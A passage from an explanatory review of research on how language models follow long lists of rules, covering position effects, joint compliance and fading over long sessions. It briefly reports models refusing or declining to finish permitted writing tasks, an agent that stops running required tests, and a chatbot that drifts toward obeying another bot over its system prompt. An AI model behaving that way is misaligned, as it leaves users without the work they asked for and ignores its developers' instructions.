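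The study can't fully separate position from length, because a 100th rule exists only in lists of at least 100. The estimate for late rules therefore depends on the assumption that the effects of length and position add up, as Kutomanov acknowledges. In a third of the requests, the model also lost its place in the text, and every replacement after that point counted as a failure. That shouldn't produce a false position effect, because the words appear in random order, so the failures fall on early and late rules alike.

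A more serious limitation is that the prompt always put the rules before the text, which leaves the cause of the decline unclear. Kutomanov suggests that each rule interferes with the ones after it, so interference builds up along the list. But when the model writes its answer, the whole list can be near the start of a long context. In that arrangement, the theories of attention in the previous section already predict a decline from the first rule to the last, even without interference between rules. Placing the same list after the text would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it would change where the rules sit in the context but not their order in the list.

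List position was also one of the weaker influences in the experiment. With eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, and nearly all of them right when the text had 64 distinct words. Going from rare replacements to replacing every word lowered accuracy by about nine logits, and each doubling of a word's position in the answer lowered it by 2.67 logits. Kutomanov puts the model's capacity at 37 or 38 rules, the longest list at which it makes 95% of the replacements correctly when the other demands of the task are low. The capacity falls to 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing.

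### Results that point the other way

A benchmark from January 2026 is closer to the shop's situation in that its rules are in a system prompt. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews, help entries and internal memos. Each of the 4,000 prompts contained between 1 and 20 rules in shuffled order, drawn from a pool of 21. Programs checked the formal rules, such as answering in JSON or keeping sentences under 25 words. GPT-4o mini judged the rest, such as supporting every claim in the text.

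Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B and two Llama models followed the early rules more reliably. Mixtral, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on later ones. At the very end of the list, compliance by Claude and Gemini spiked for the 19th rule and dropped abruptly for the 20th.

The researchers averaged each position's score over every prompt long enough to have a rule there, which mixes the effect of position with that of list length. The score for first place includes lists of all lengths from 1 to 20, while the score for 20th place includes only lists of 20. Suppose a model follows 95% of the rules in lists of up to 15 and 85% in longer ones, regardless of position. If all lengths are equally common, it scores 92.5% for first place and 85% for 20th, so the chart would show a primacy effect even though position made no difference.

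Nearly all the models got worse with more than 15 rules, so this problem probably exaggerates the primacy effect in Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. It would tend to hide a recency effect, so the results for Mixtral, Claude and Gemini are more convincing.

The drop at 20th place is weaker evidence. If list lengths were equally common, only about 200 of each model's 4,000 responses involved a 20th rule, and the rules varied widely in difficulty. Gemini followed 15 of the 21 rules at least 98% of the time, but followed the one about arranging the body into lists only 42% of the time. The researchers balanced how often each rule appeared at each list length, but they couldn't directly balance its place within the list. If a few too many difficult rules landed in 20th place, that could explain some of the drop.

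Purpura and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture explain the opposite preferences. For example, they suggest that Claude and Gemini may share Mixtral's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. They couldn't verify this for models whose designs are secret.

An older experiment also found that models given the same task differed in whether they included early or late items more often. As Kutomanov recounts, Li and colleagues asked models to write texts containing 3 to 20 given words, and shuffled the words repeatedly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 included the early words more often, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 included the late ones more often. Since the two sizes of Llama 2 differed, a model's family does not reliably predict which words it will include more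 often.

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's position in a list and how well it was followed. They tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on 538 questions, each with ten instructions attached in random order. The instructions covered things like word counts, forbidden words and punctuation, all of which programs could check. Compliance fell as instructions were added, and the researchers looked for a dip in the middle of the list that might explain this. The models generally followed the middle instructions no worse than the first or last.

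### Five rules at once or one after another

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the same five instructions. The researchers added coding instructions, such as a maximum line length or a documentation style, to 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. In one condition, the model received all five in a numbered list and wrote the program once. In the other, it wrote a program without them and then revised it as the instructions arrived one per turn, and the researchers scored only the final version.

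The study covered 31 models, but only 24 were included for the contest problems because the other seven failed to give complete responses. The compliance rates below are averages of the published scores for each position.

| Tasks and presentation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, one list | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Everyday tasks, successive turns | 74.7% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
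| Contest problems, one list | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
| Contest problems, successive turns | 69.7% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 73.9% |

When the instructions came in a single list, models did best on the first one. On the everyday tasks, 27 of the 31 models followed the first instruction more often than the fifth. When the instructions came in successive turns instead, all 31 followed the fifth more often than the first. The everyday tasks also produced the U-shape familiar from retrieval tests, where models do better on the first and last items than on those in the middle, even though the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long. A position effect evidently doesn't require a long context, though the effects here are only a few percentage points.

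Because both conditions used the same instructions in the same order, neither the difficulty of particular rules nor their number can explain the reversal. In the list, the model reads the fifth instruction together with the others. With successive turns, the model revises the program specifically to satisfy the fifth instruction, and no later revision can undo the result. Four later revisions could undo the work done for the first instruction. The advantage of the last turn is therefore weak evidence that a model would favor the last rule in a system prompt.

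The single-list scores also differ in shape from Kutomanov's curve. Kutomanov found almost no loss over the first eight rules, then a growing loss. On the everyday tasks, most of the loss comes between the first instruction and the second, and scores recover slightly by the fifth. This looks more like a small advantage for the first instruction than a loss that accumulates along the list.

### What could reconcile the findings

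List length explains part of the disagreement. In Kutomanov's fitted curve, the tenth rule is less than 0.2 logits worse than the first, a drop in compliance of at most four or five percentage points. Elder and colleagues compared compliance rates based on 538 answers per position, so each rate had a margin of error of about four points. Their test could easily have missed an effect of that size, so their result is compatible with a larger penalty at the 100th rule.

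This result is a problem for the idea that models favor early rules whenever they begin to struggle. Given ten instructions, the five models followed only 39% to 66% of them, yet showed no consistent preference for the early ones. They may have failed because many of the instructions were hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. A long list might still produce a primacy effect, even if rules that are hard to combine do not. No study here varied list length separately from how hard the rules were to combine.

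The effect of position also depends on the model, but a model doesn't seem to follow the same end of the list better in every test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed later rules better in the tests by Purpura and colleagues. In IFScale's lists of 100, however, they missed late rules about 2.7 times as often as early ones. They also did better on the first of five coding instructions than on the last, by 2.7 points for Claude and 4.6 for Gemini on the everyday tasks. The lists in which they followed later rules better fall between these two lengths, so list length alone can't explain the reversal. Other possible reasons are the kind of rule, the task, and the imperfect balance of difficult rules across positions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's position effect on one benchmark will hold for a different prompt.

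The best order can also depend on how difficult each rule is. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, arranged the same constraints in different orders and measured how closely each order ran from hardest to easiest. Models of different sizes and architectures performed best when the hardest constraints came first, but constraints on content and on how the answer starts and ends did worse in this order.

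This finding could follow from an ordinary primacy effect, even one that lowers compliance with every late rule by the same number of logits. Suppose that number is 0.5. A rule that the model would otherwise follow 98% of the time drops to 96.7%, while a harder one that it would follow 60% of the time drops to 48%. Overall compliance is therefore higher when the harder rule comes first.

*Order Matters* offers a different explanation, based on the importance a model assigns to each constraint as it writes. Accuracy on a type of constraint was strongly correlated with this importance, and putting hard constraints before easy ones raised the importance of most types. The correlation fits the idea that order works through attention, but causation could also run the other way, with a constraint getting more weight because the model is about to follow it.

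Because difficulty affects whether a rule is followed, the order of rules in these studies needs to be random. Kutomanov shuffled the rules, as did Elder and colleagues, so hard ones were no more likely to come late. Zhong and colleagues shuffled their 30 candidate instructions for each task, but a language model then went down the list and kept only those that were relevant and didn't conflict with an earlier choice. The fifth instruction therefore had to be compatible with the four before it, which could make it slightly different in kind from the first. This adds some doubt to the small primacy effect in single lists.

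Developers don't order the rules in a working system prompt at random, so a rule's position may be related to its difficulty. If the shop's developer started with simple rules about tone and later added a multi-step rating protocol and conditional rules about refunds, the list runs roughly from easy to hard. The model would then follow the last rules less often even if position had no effect, and any primacy effect would add to the difference. McMillan's experiment with coding agents, which a later section covers, avoids this problem by testing the same rule at different positions in the file.

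## How the number of rules lowers compliance at every position

Suppose the shop's developer starts with ten rules and later adds thirty more at the bottom. Every rule applies to every case, and the agent follows each one 97% of the time, both before and after the change. With ten rules, the agent handles 74% of cases without missing any. With forty, it does so in only 30% of cases. Three-quarters of the missed rules are now among the thirty new ones, because those make up three-quarters of the list. Position has no effect in this example, but to the developer the agent seems to have become unreliable and to skip mostly late rules.

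If an agent follows each of n rules independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ, called the joint compliance rate.

| Compliance with each rule | 10 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

To follow all forty rules in 95% of cases, the shop's agent could miss each rule only about once in 780 cases. In practice, it can miss rules more often and still reach 95%, because only the rules that apply to a case count. For example, a question about delivery times doesn't require an identity check, so the agent can't break that rule when answering it.

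The formula accounts for accumulation, where more rules give the model more chances to miss one. It leaves out load, where the model follows each rule less often as the list gets longer. Kutomanov used a word-swapping experiment to estimate load separately from position.

### Predicting joint compliance

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured both effects on the same tasks. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, has 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten added instructions, such as using exactly two bullet points or no commas. The researchers combined only instructions they considered compatible and used programs to check the answers.

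The table compares measured joint compliance with two predictions calculated from the published averages. The first assumes that a model follows each of ten instructions as often as it follows an instruction given alone. The second uses how often the model actually follows each instruction in a list of ten.

| Model | One instruction alone | Each of ten | All ten, first prediction | All ten, second prediction | All ten, measured |
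|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

For GPT-4o, accumulation alone would lower joint compliance from 94% to 54%, and load accounts for the rest of the drop to 21%. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully for six models, using a separate rate for each type of instruction. When they multiplied the rates for instructions given alone, their estimates of joint compliance at ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with only 2 points when they used the rates for instructions given together. Treating the instructions as independent is therefore a good approximation here, provided the rates come from lists of the same length.

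A regression that used only the number of instructions also came within 2 points, but it didn't extrapolate far. It predicted the result for ten instructions to within 3 points when fitted to lists of up to nine, but missed by 15 when fitted to lists of up to five. A developer who tests an agent with five rules therefore learns little about how it will perform with forty.

Some of the drop in compliance that seems to come from the number of rules may come from a clash between two particular rules. When Harada and colleagues tested six instructions on coding style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 2% of the time when it had all six. They attribute this to the growing number of instructions. However, the rates at which Claude followed every instruction in a list also fit a simpler explanation, that the line limit clashes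 with just one of the other five rules. If the combinations were random, both rules would appear in 40% of the lists of four, 67% of the lists of five, and every list of six. Claude could then follow every instruction at most 60%, 33% and 0% of the time, and its scores were 48%, 29% and 1%. The other rule could be the one requiring a license notice, since the standard notice has lines close to the limit. Ten rules form 45 pairs and forty form 780, so an unnoticed clash has far more chances to occur in a longer prompt.

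### Do rules fail independently?

The largest test of independence covers newer models and harder rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. Programs made 369,753 checks, including 55,645 on combinations of constraints that Vasileva had deliberately made impossible to satisfy.

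When the constraints could all be met together, the models met a single constraint about 72% of the time, and each added constraint cut that rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Given eight constraints, they met 41% of them on average and all eight in 5.7% of the texts. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met every constraint in a list at least half the time for lists of up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

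Vasileva then checked whether pairs of constraints tended to fail together, using a correlation that is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average was 0.067, and the high values came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, failing to write an exact number of sentences had a correlation of 0.50 with failing to spell a word with the sentences' first letters, because a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that joint compliance collapses because constraints accumulate, rather than because pairs of them interfere with each other.

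Small correlations can still add up across many pairs. In lists of six, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of its constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. In lists of five, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of its constraints, so independent failures would have let it meet all five 33% of the time, but it also did so at least 50% of the time. Failures must therefore cluster in certain responses. Refusals are one likely reason, since a model that declines to write the text fails most of its constraints at once. With such clustering, the formula pⁿ underestimates joint compliance.

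When Vasileva shuffled the constraints, their order hardly mattered. Within each list length, the correlation between a constraint's position and compliance with it averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign changed from one length to another. This measure could miss a dip in the middle of the list, but it would show a steady decline from first to last. In these short lists, adding a constraint lowered compliance at every position far more than moving one did.

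### Which rules suffer most

Some kinds of constraint lost much more compliance than others:

| Constraint | Given alone | Average over lists of 1 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | 86% | 30% |

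Structural constraints, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, lost 7.3% of the compliance they had when given alone with each added constraint. Lexical constraints, which concern particular words or letters, lost 3.6%. In an earlier version of the study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, relational constraints, which involve dependencies between several items, degraded fastest, according to Vasileva's conference abstract. The type that degrades most therefore seems to depend on the mix of constraints and models, but lexical constraints held up better in both versions.

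Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of some constraints throughout the text but can meet others with a single decision. In support, constraints that models often narrowly missed, such as an exact word count, tended to degrade fastest. There are exceptions, such as avoiding a given letter. This takes attention at every word, but models managed it 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 45% of the time in lists of eight or more.

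If the explanation is right, a long prompt might reduce compliance with the shop's multi-step rating protocol more than with its identity check, which is a single action. This is a guess, because the study contains no procedures, conditional rules or tool calls.

The study may also overstate how quickly models reach their limit. Most could write only 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. With a higher token limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 88% of its compliance with each added constraint, up from 73%. Kutomanov's objection to IFScale also applies here, since one short text has to satisfy all the constraints. About 98% of the random combinations of twelve constraints failed Vasileva's compatibility check, and the ones that passed could still be very hard to satisfy. An agent's rules on tone, refunds and billing mostly concern different actions, so they interfere with each other less.

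Planning, revision and repeated attempts helped only a little. Telling three models to plan first made no consistent difference. Having a model check and revise its own text raised joint compliance by 0 to 11.5 points. Models could handle one or two more constraints when they had five attempts per prompt and success required only one attempt to meet every constraint. This gain was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would give, because the models tended to fail the same prompts each time.

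### From 10 to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists closer in length to a working system prompt. Five models wrote short essays, given 10 to 160 rules at a time. Every list included the same five rules: a word count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each list length, and the table gives the share that followed every rule.

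| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav describes the rate of full compliance as zero for every model by 80 rules. This is almost exact, since only four of the 800 essays written under 80 rules followed all of them.

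Accumulation alone can't explain this drop. If each further set of ten rules were as hard as the first and independent of it, Claude Sonnet 5 would follow all of them 77% of the time at 40 rules and 60% at 80. The actual rates were 24% and 0%. The mix of rules can't explain the drop either, because Eliav found that models that could follow the five rules common to every list when the list was short failed to do so when it was long. The models may not be forgetting the rules, though, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay may push the essay past its word limit.

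Another version of the experiment put the whole block of rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt. At 160 rules, this raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. In both versions the rules came before the essay task, and the system prompt was empty when the rules were in the user's message, so the move barely changed their position in the context and didn't change their order. The differences probably reflect how each model treats text labeled as coming from the developer or the user, so they provide little evidence about the effects of early and late placement.

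### Length without extra rules

Adding rules also makes the prompt longer, so any of these declines could in principle come from the added length rather than the extra demands. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a small test with Qwen3-4B, reported in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. The model had to carry out users' requests over several turns by calling tools.

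| System prompt | Average input length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 tokens | 22.9 |
| Default, written twice | 452 tokens | 23.6 |
| Default plus two instructions | 302 tokens | 36.0 |
| Default plus all four instructions | 448 tokens | 37.5 |

Writing the prompt twice nearly doubled its length but hardly changed the score. Adding four instructions instead made the prompt almost as long and raised the score by nearly 15 points. Most of that gain came from the first two, which were to stop once the model had fulfilled the request and to check each tool's requirements before calling it.

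The test used one small model and one run per prompt. Scores on this benchmark can vary by up to 3 points between runs, so only the large gain is clear. The score also measures whether the model completed its tasks, not whether it followed each instruction. The longest input is under 500 tokens, so the result can't rule out harm from length in a 12,000-token prompt. It does show that more rules aren't always worse. A developer who deletes useful rules to improve compliance with the rest may lose more than they gain.

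### How many rules current models can handle

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports a May 2026 repeat of IFScale, the required-words test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, first re-ran three of the original models and got similar curves, within 3 points for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words.

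The newer models included every word at 500, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words:

| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Starts missing words at about 750, and misses nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Includes about half at 5,000, apart from refusals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Does very well up to 5,000, then often uses up its output on reasoning and writes little or no report |
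| GPT-5.5 | Includes 99% up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000, then sometimes declines to finish |

Arize puts the typical limit at about 2,000 words, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier. It plans a formal paper, but no research paper seems to have confirmed the gain yet. The sample was small, with 92 requests to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek across all list lengths. Arize didn't report whether the models missed late words more often than early ones, so it's unclear whether the primacy effect in the original results persists in newer models.

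A model that scores 99% at 5,000 words has still left out about 50 of the words it was told to include. If those 50 were rules like the identity check, the agent would be unusable.

How many rules a model can follow depends heavily on the kind of rule. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the 5,000 required words in Arize's test, but met only 53% of the constraints in Vasileva's lists of twelve. Compliance with rules to include a word also stayed high in Vasileva's study. A model can place the word anywhere in a report, and doesn't have to judge whether the rule applies, carry out steps in order or choose between tools.

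Other benchmarks include more of what agents do. *Harness-IF* (2026) sorts 642 rules for coding agents into seven families, including workflow, conditional logic and tool use, which a list of required words doesn't test. Kutomanov describes an earlier study of long, real-world instructions, where even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. The models struggled most with complex structures and descriptions of tools.

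Rules that resemble ordinary requests may be easier to follow. In multi-turn conversations with several constraints, *ComplexIF* (2026) found that models met 90.6% of requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a given scope, but only 37.5% of precise format constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact place in the text. Part of that gap could come from grading, because checking a persona usually takes a human or a language model, and models can grade leniently. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to ten instructions, it passed 66% of them as fully compliant, while the checking programs passed 21%.

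The shop has forty rules, far fewer than the 2,000 words that Arize's models could include but many more than the six constraints that Vasileva's best model could reliably combine. Neither figure measures how often an agent will check a customer's identity when a customer requests a refund.

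## Position and session length in working agents

McMillan's May 2026 experiment tested the effect of instruction position on Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent doing ordinary programming work. The agent read its rules from a configuration file called CLAUDE.md. Over 1,650 sessions, it wrote or changed 16,050 functions, and a program checked whether each one began with the required comment.

### One rule in five places

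To test position, McMillan ran 50 Claude Sonnet 4.6 sessions with the rule at each of five places in a 250-line file. Each set of 50 sessions covered the same five programming tasks.

| Line with the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

Compliance was highest when the rule was at the top and lowest when it was at the bottom, which fits the developers' complaint. But the main statistical test gave a p-value of 0.83, so differences at least this large would be common even if position had no effect. Separate tests for a steady decline and a U-shape found no evidence of either. The agent left out the comment in about a third of functions even when the rule was on line 2, so a late position can't have been the main reason for the omissions.

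The test could still have missed a small effect. Compliance differed by 5.9 points between the top and bottom of the file, and McMillan puts the margin of error for the largest differences at 5.9 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to almost 12 points. McMillan concludes that the data exclude effects above about six points, but that holds only for positions with nearly equal scores. An effect of ten points is unlikely, because in McMillan's simulations the main test detected a change of that size from moving the rule to one end about 99% of the time. The data are still compatible with a loss of five or six points at the bottom of the file.

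McMillan has evidence that file length doesn't affect compliance, but no comparable evidence that position doesn't. Compliance was 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% in files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect over some effect by about ten to one. Spreading the project's instructions over several files, or contradicting the rule in a second file, also made no detectable difference.

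The top-to-bottom gap is 0.26 logits. On Kutomanov's curve, the 39th rule in a list loses about 0.6 logits, which would lower compliance from 67.7% to about 53%. McMillan's test would very probably have detected a drop that large. However, the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Kutomanov's lists contained only word swaps of the same kind, while McMillan filled the rest of the file with text on topics typical of such files, which may interfere less with the rule.

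The result may not hold in much longer prompts. The 250-line file was about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, at most a quarter of the shop's system prompt. McMillan also tested the middle and bottom positions in 100-line and 500-line files and found no sign that position mattered more in the longer one, but even the 500-line file was only about 5,000 tokens.

It also does not settle whether position affects other kinds of rules. Each new function gave the agent another chance to add the comment, but the shop's identity check and rating protocol apply less often, so whether the agent follows them could depend more on position.

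McMillan tested all five positions only with Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Opus 4.6, McMillan compared a rule at the top of a single file with a deliberately difficult setup that put the rule in the middle and added a second file and a contradicting instruction. Compliance was 54.9% in the simple setup and 57.7% in the difficult one, a difference within the range of chance. The comparison shows no sign of a position effect, but it changed three things at once and never put the rule at the bottom.

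Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, according to *A Practical Guide to Claude Code Memory*, a blog post that cites Anthropic's documentation. The experiment therefore tested standing rules near the start of the context but outside the system prompt.

### Compliance over the course of a session

As a session grows, the rules in a configuration file stay in the same order but get further from the latest text, as with the shop's system prompt. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a session with a 200,000-token window, where a 4,200-token system prompt loads first. Suppose a 2,500-token configuration file comes right after that prompt, ignoring the other material that loads at the start.

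When the context reaches 50,000 tokens, a rule on line 2 of the file is about 45,800 tokens from the model's output and a rule on the last line is about 43,300 tokens away, a difference of under 6%. Moving a rule within the file changes this distance by at most 2,500 tokens, while the session changes it by more than 40,000. McMillan's five places are therefore a reasonable test of list position but barely test the effect of distance. If distance matters, compliance should change mainly as the session goes on.

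The agent included the comment less often as a session went on, and this was the largest effect McMillan measured. On average, the odds that a function included the comment fell by 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that included the comment 80% of the time in its first function would include it 60% of the time in its eighteenth. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data and says it needs independent replication.

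The average hides large differences between tasks. Two of the five tasks produced only one function or so per session, with compliance of 83% and 84%. The other three were long enough to show a trend:

| Task | Functions per session | Overall compliance | Change in odds with each further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | No detectable change |
| Rework an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
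| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

Compliance showed no overall decline in the login sessions, which were about as long as the others, so writing a lot of code is not enough to make compliance decline. Overall compliance differed by 26 points between the sidebar and dashboard tasks, far more than between any two positions in the file. Those tasks differ in many ways, and it's unclear which difference caused the gap.

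The decline was also uneven. About two-thirds of the sessions with a configuration file had at least one omission, and in those sessions the first one typically came at the fourth function. After that omission, the agent still included the comment 55% of the time. McMillan suggests two possible processes, which the data don't separate. In some sessions the agent may never properly adopt the rule, which would produce early omissions, and in others a rule that the agent has been following may gradually lose its influence.

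Compliance also depended on the kind of code. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files, which define reusable parts of the interface, was 98% over the first three functions, 66% over the next twelve and 14% after that. In page and layout files, it stayed high throughout. Agents wrote more page and layout files late in the session, so overall compliance appeared to recover even while it was still falling in component files.

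The odds also fell on a second, larger codebase, by 6.6% per function, and with Opus 4.6, by 2.9% per function. This decline resembles the one Kutomanov found within a single long answer. In both experiments, however, the number of tokens since the rule grows with the amount of work the model has done. An agent's earlier functions are also in its context, so a few without the comment might serve as examples for the next one. McMillan treats the mechanism as an open question.

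Each of McMillan's sessions started from a single request, whereas people usually work with Claude Code over many turns. A long session may also go through compaction. Claude Code then reloads the project's main configuration file from disk, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), but it reloads rules from files in subfolders only when the agent reads a file that triggers them. Such a rule may be missing from the context until then, so a developer who sees an agent skip it would need to check whether it was in the context before concluding that the agent overlooked a distant instruction.

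### Fading in long conversations

Developers who build agents often report that the agents follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose system prompt requires it to run the tests after every edit. As the conversation grows, the agent stops running them, although the instruction is still in its context. The paper attributes this to attention shifting toward recent messages. This is plausible, but few studies have measured attention alongside compliance.

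In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction always to reply in French. To measure compliance at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question and had a program score the answer. Across 200 of these conversations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gradually stopped following its system prompt as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could infer only from what that copy wrote.

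The researchers then tracked attention in one head of a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution would instead shrink the share with every new token, whether it came from the user or the model.

Li and colleagues argue geometrically that the model's own words produce vectors close to those already in the context, while the other speaker's words can introduce new directions, which leaves less attention for the prompt. The model doesn't write tool results either, so an agent might lose some attention to its rules each time it reads one. This is only a guess, because the experiment had no tools.

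Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention and compliance fell together. They also artificially increased attention to the system prompt, which improved compliance and reduced general performance less than two other remedies did. This makes a causal role for attention more plausible. The study is mainly of historical interest now. The smaller Llama model had a context window of 4,096 tokens, about a third the length of the shop's system prompt.

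Later studies followed models over more turns. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 71 conversations about images, each with up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added lasting instructions about the form of the answers, such as starting every sentence with a certain letter. Average compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

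The number of instructions grew from one at the first turn to as many as six, usually by the tenth. Claude followed a single instruction every time but only 74% of instructions when there were six. Gemini's compliance fell from 68% to 40%. Both drops are larger than the average drop over 20 turns, so the growing number of instructions could account for the whole decline. Conversation length could also explain the drops, because the models had six instructions only in later turns.

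A second version of the test kept the same instructions but repeated them all at the end of the input. This raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, and Claude's rose from 77% to 97%. So the models could follow most of the instructions together, and many of the failures came from where the instructions were in the context. But besides bringing the instructions closer to the answer, the repetition stated each one twice and gathered them from all over the conversation into one place. A system prompt already keeps its rules together, so repeating them might help less. A later section covers repetition as a remedy.

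Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, separated the effect of session length from that of the number of rules more clearly. They took constraints from real conversations, such as a ban on pronouns, and tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. A response counted as correct only if it satisfied every constraint in force. The table shows how much accuracy fell from the first turn to the last.

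| Constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given in the first turn | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given together in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

In the first row, the number of rules stays the same, so it can't explain the decline. The third row starts with one rule and ends with three, so part of its drop comes from the added rules. But even with all three in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. A system prompt is more like the second row, since all its rules arrive together.

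In another version, the user replaced the constraint with a new one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. Evidently a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, and its accuracy depends on how far back the instruction is, or how much has happened since. After each replacement, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first turn, so a model may still stop following a new instruction sooner when the conversation is already long.

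Some of the decline in the first two rows may be an artifact, because when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped its oldest part, which could include the constraint. To address this, they also tested a mixed version in which the constraints in force were never more than 15 turns old. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, and Gemini's by 9%. The language model used to grade responses also made errors. In a calibration test, it wrongly rejected about 12% of compliant answers, which would lower scores in general but wouldn't by itself produce a decline.

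These conversations involved no tools, but *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how far models drifted from their usual assistant style. With some models, greater drift coincided with weaker compliance with the format required for exchanging data with other software. This suggests that fading in agents can affect more than style, but it doesn't establish what caused the drift or the weaker compliance.

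In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027, first released in September 2026), Nepal, Soh and colleagues audited a GPT-4o agent that had guided young adults through four sessions of career reflection in a randomized trial. In the trial's larger study, the agent's system prompt asked for replies of one or two sentences. Early in a session 82% of replies met this limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did.

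The 20-point drop looks like fading, but it is hard to attribute to distance alone because very little text had accumulated. The agent's replies averaged 41 words and the participants' messages 27, so fifteen exchanges add only about 1,000 words, compared with the 60,000 tokens the session adds in the shop's example.

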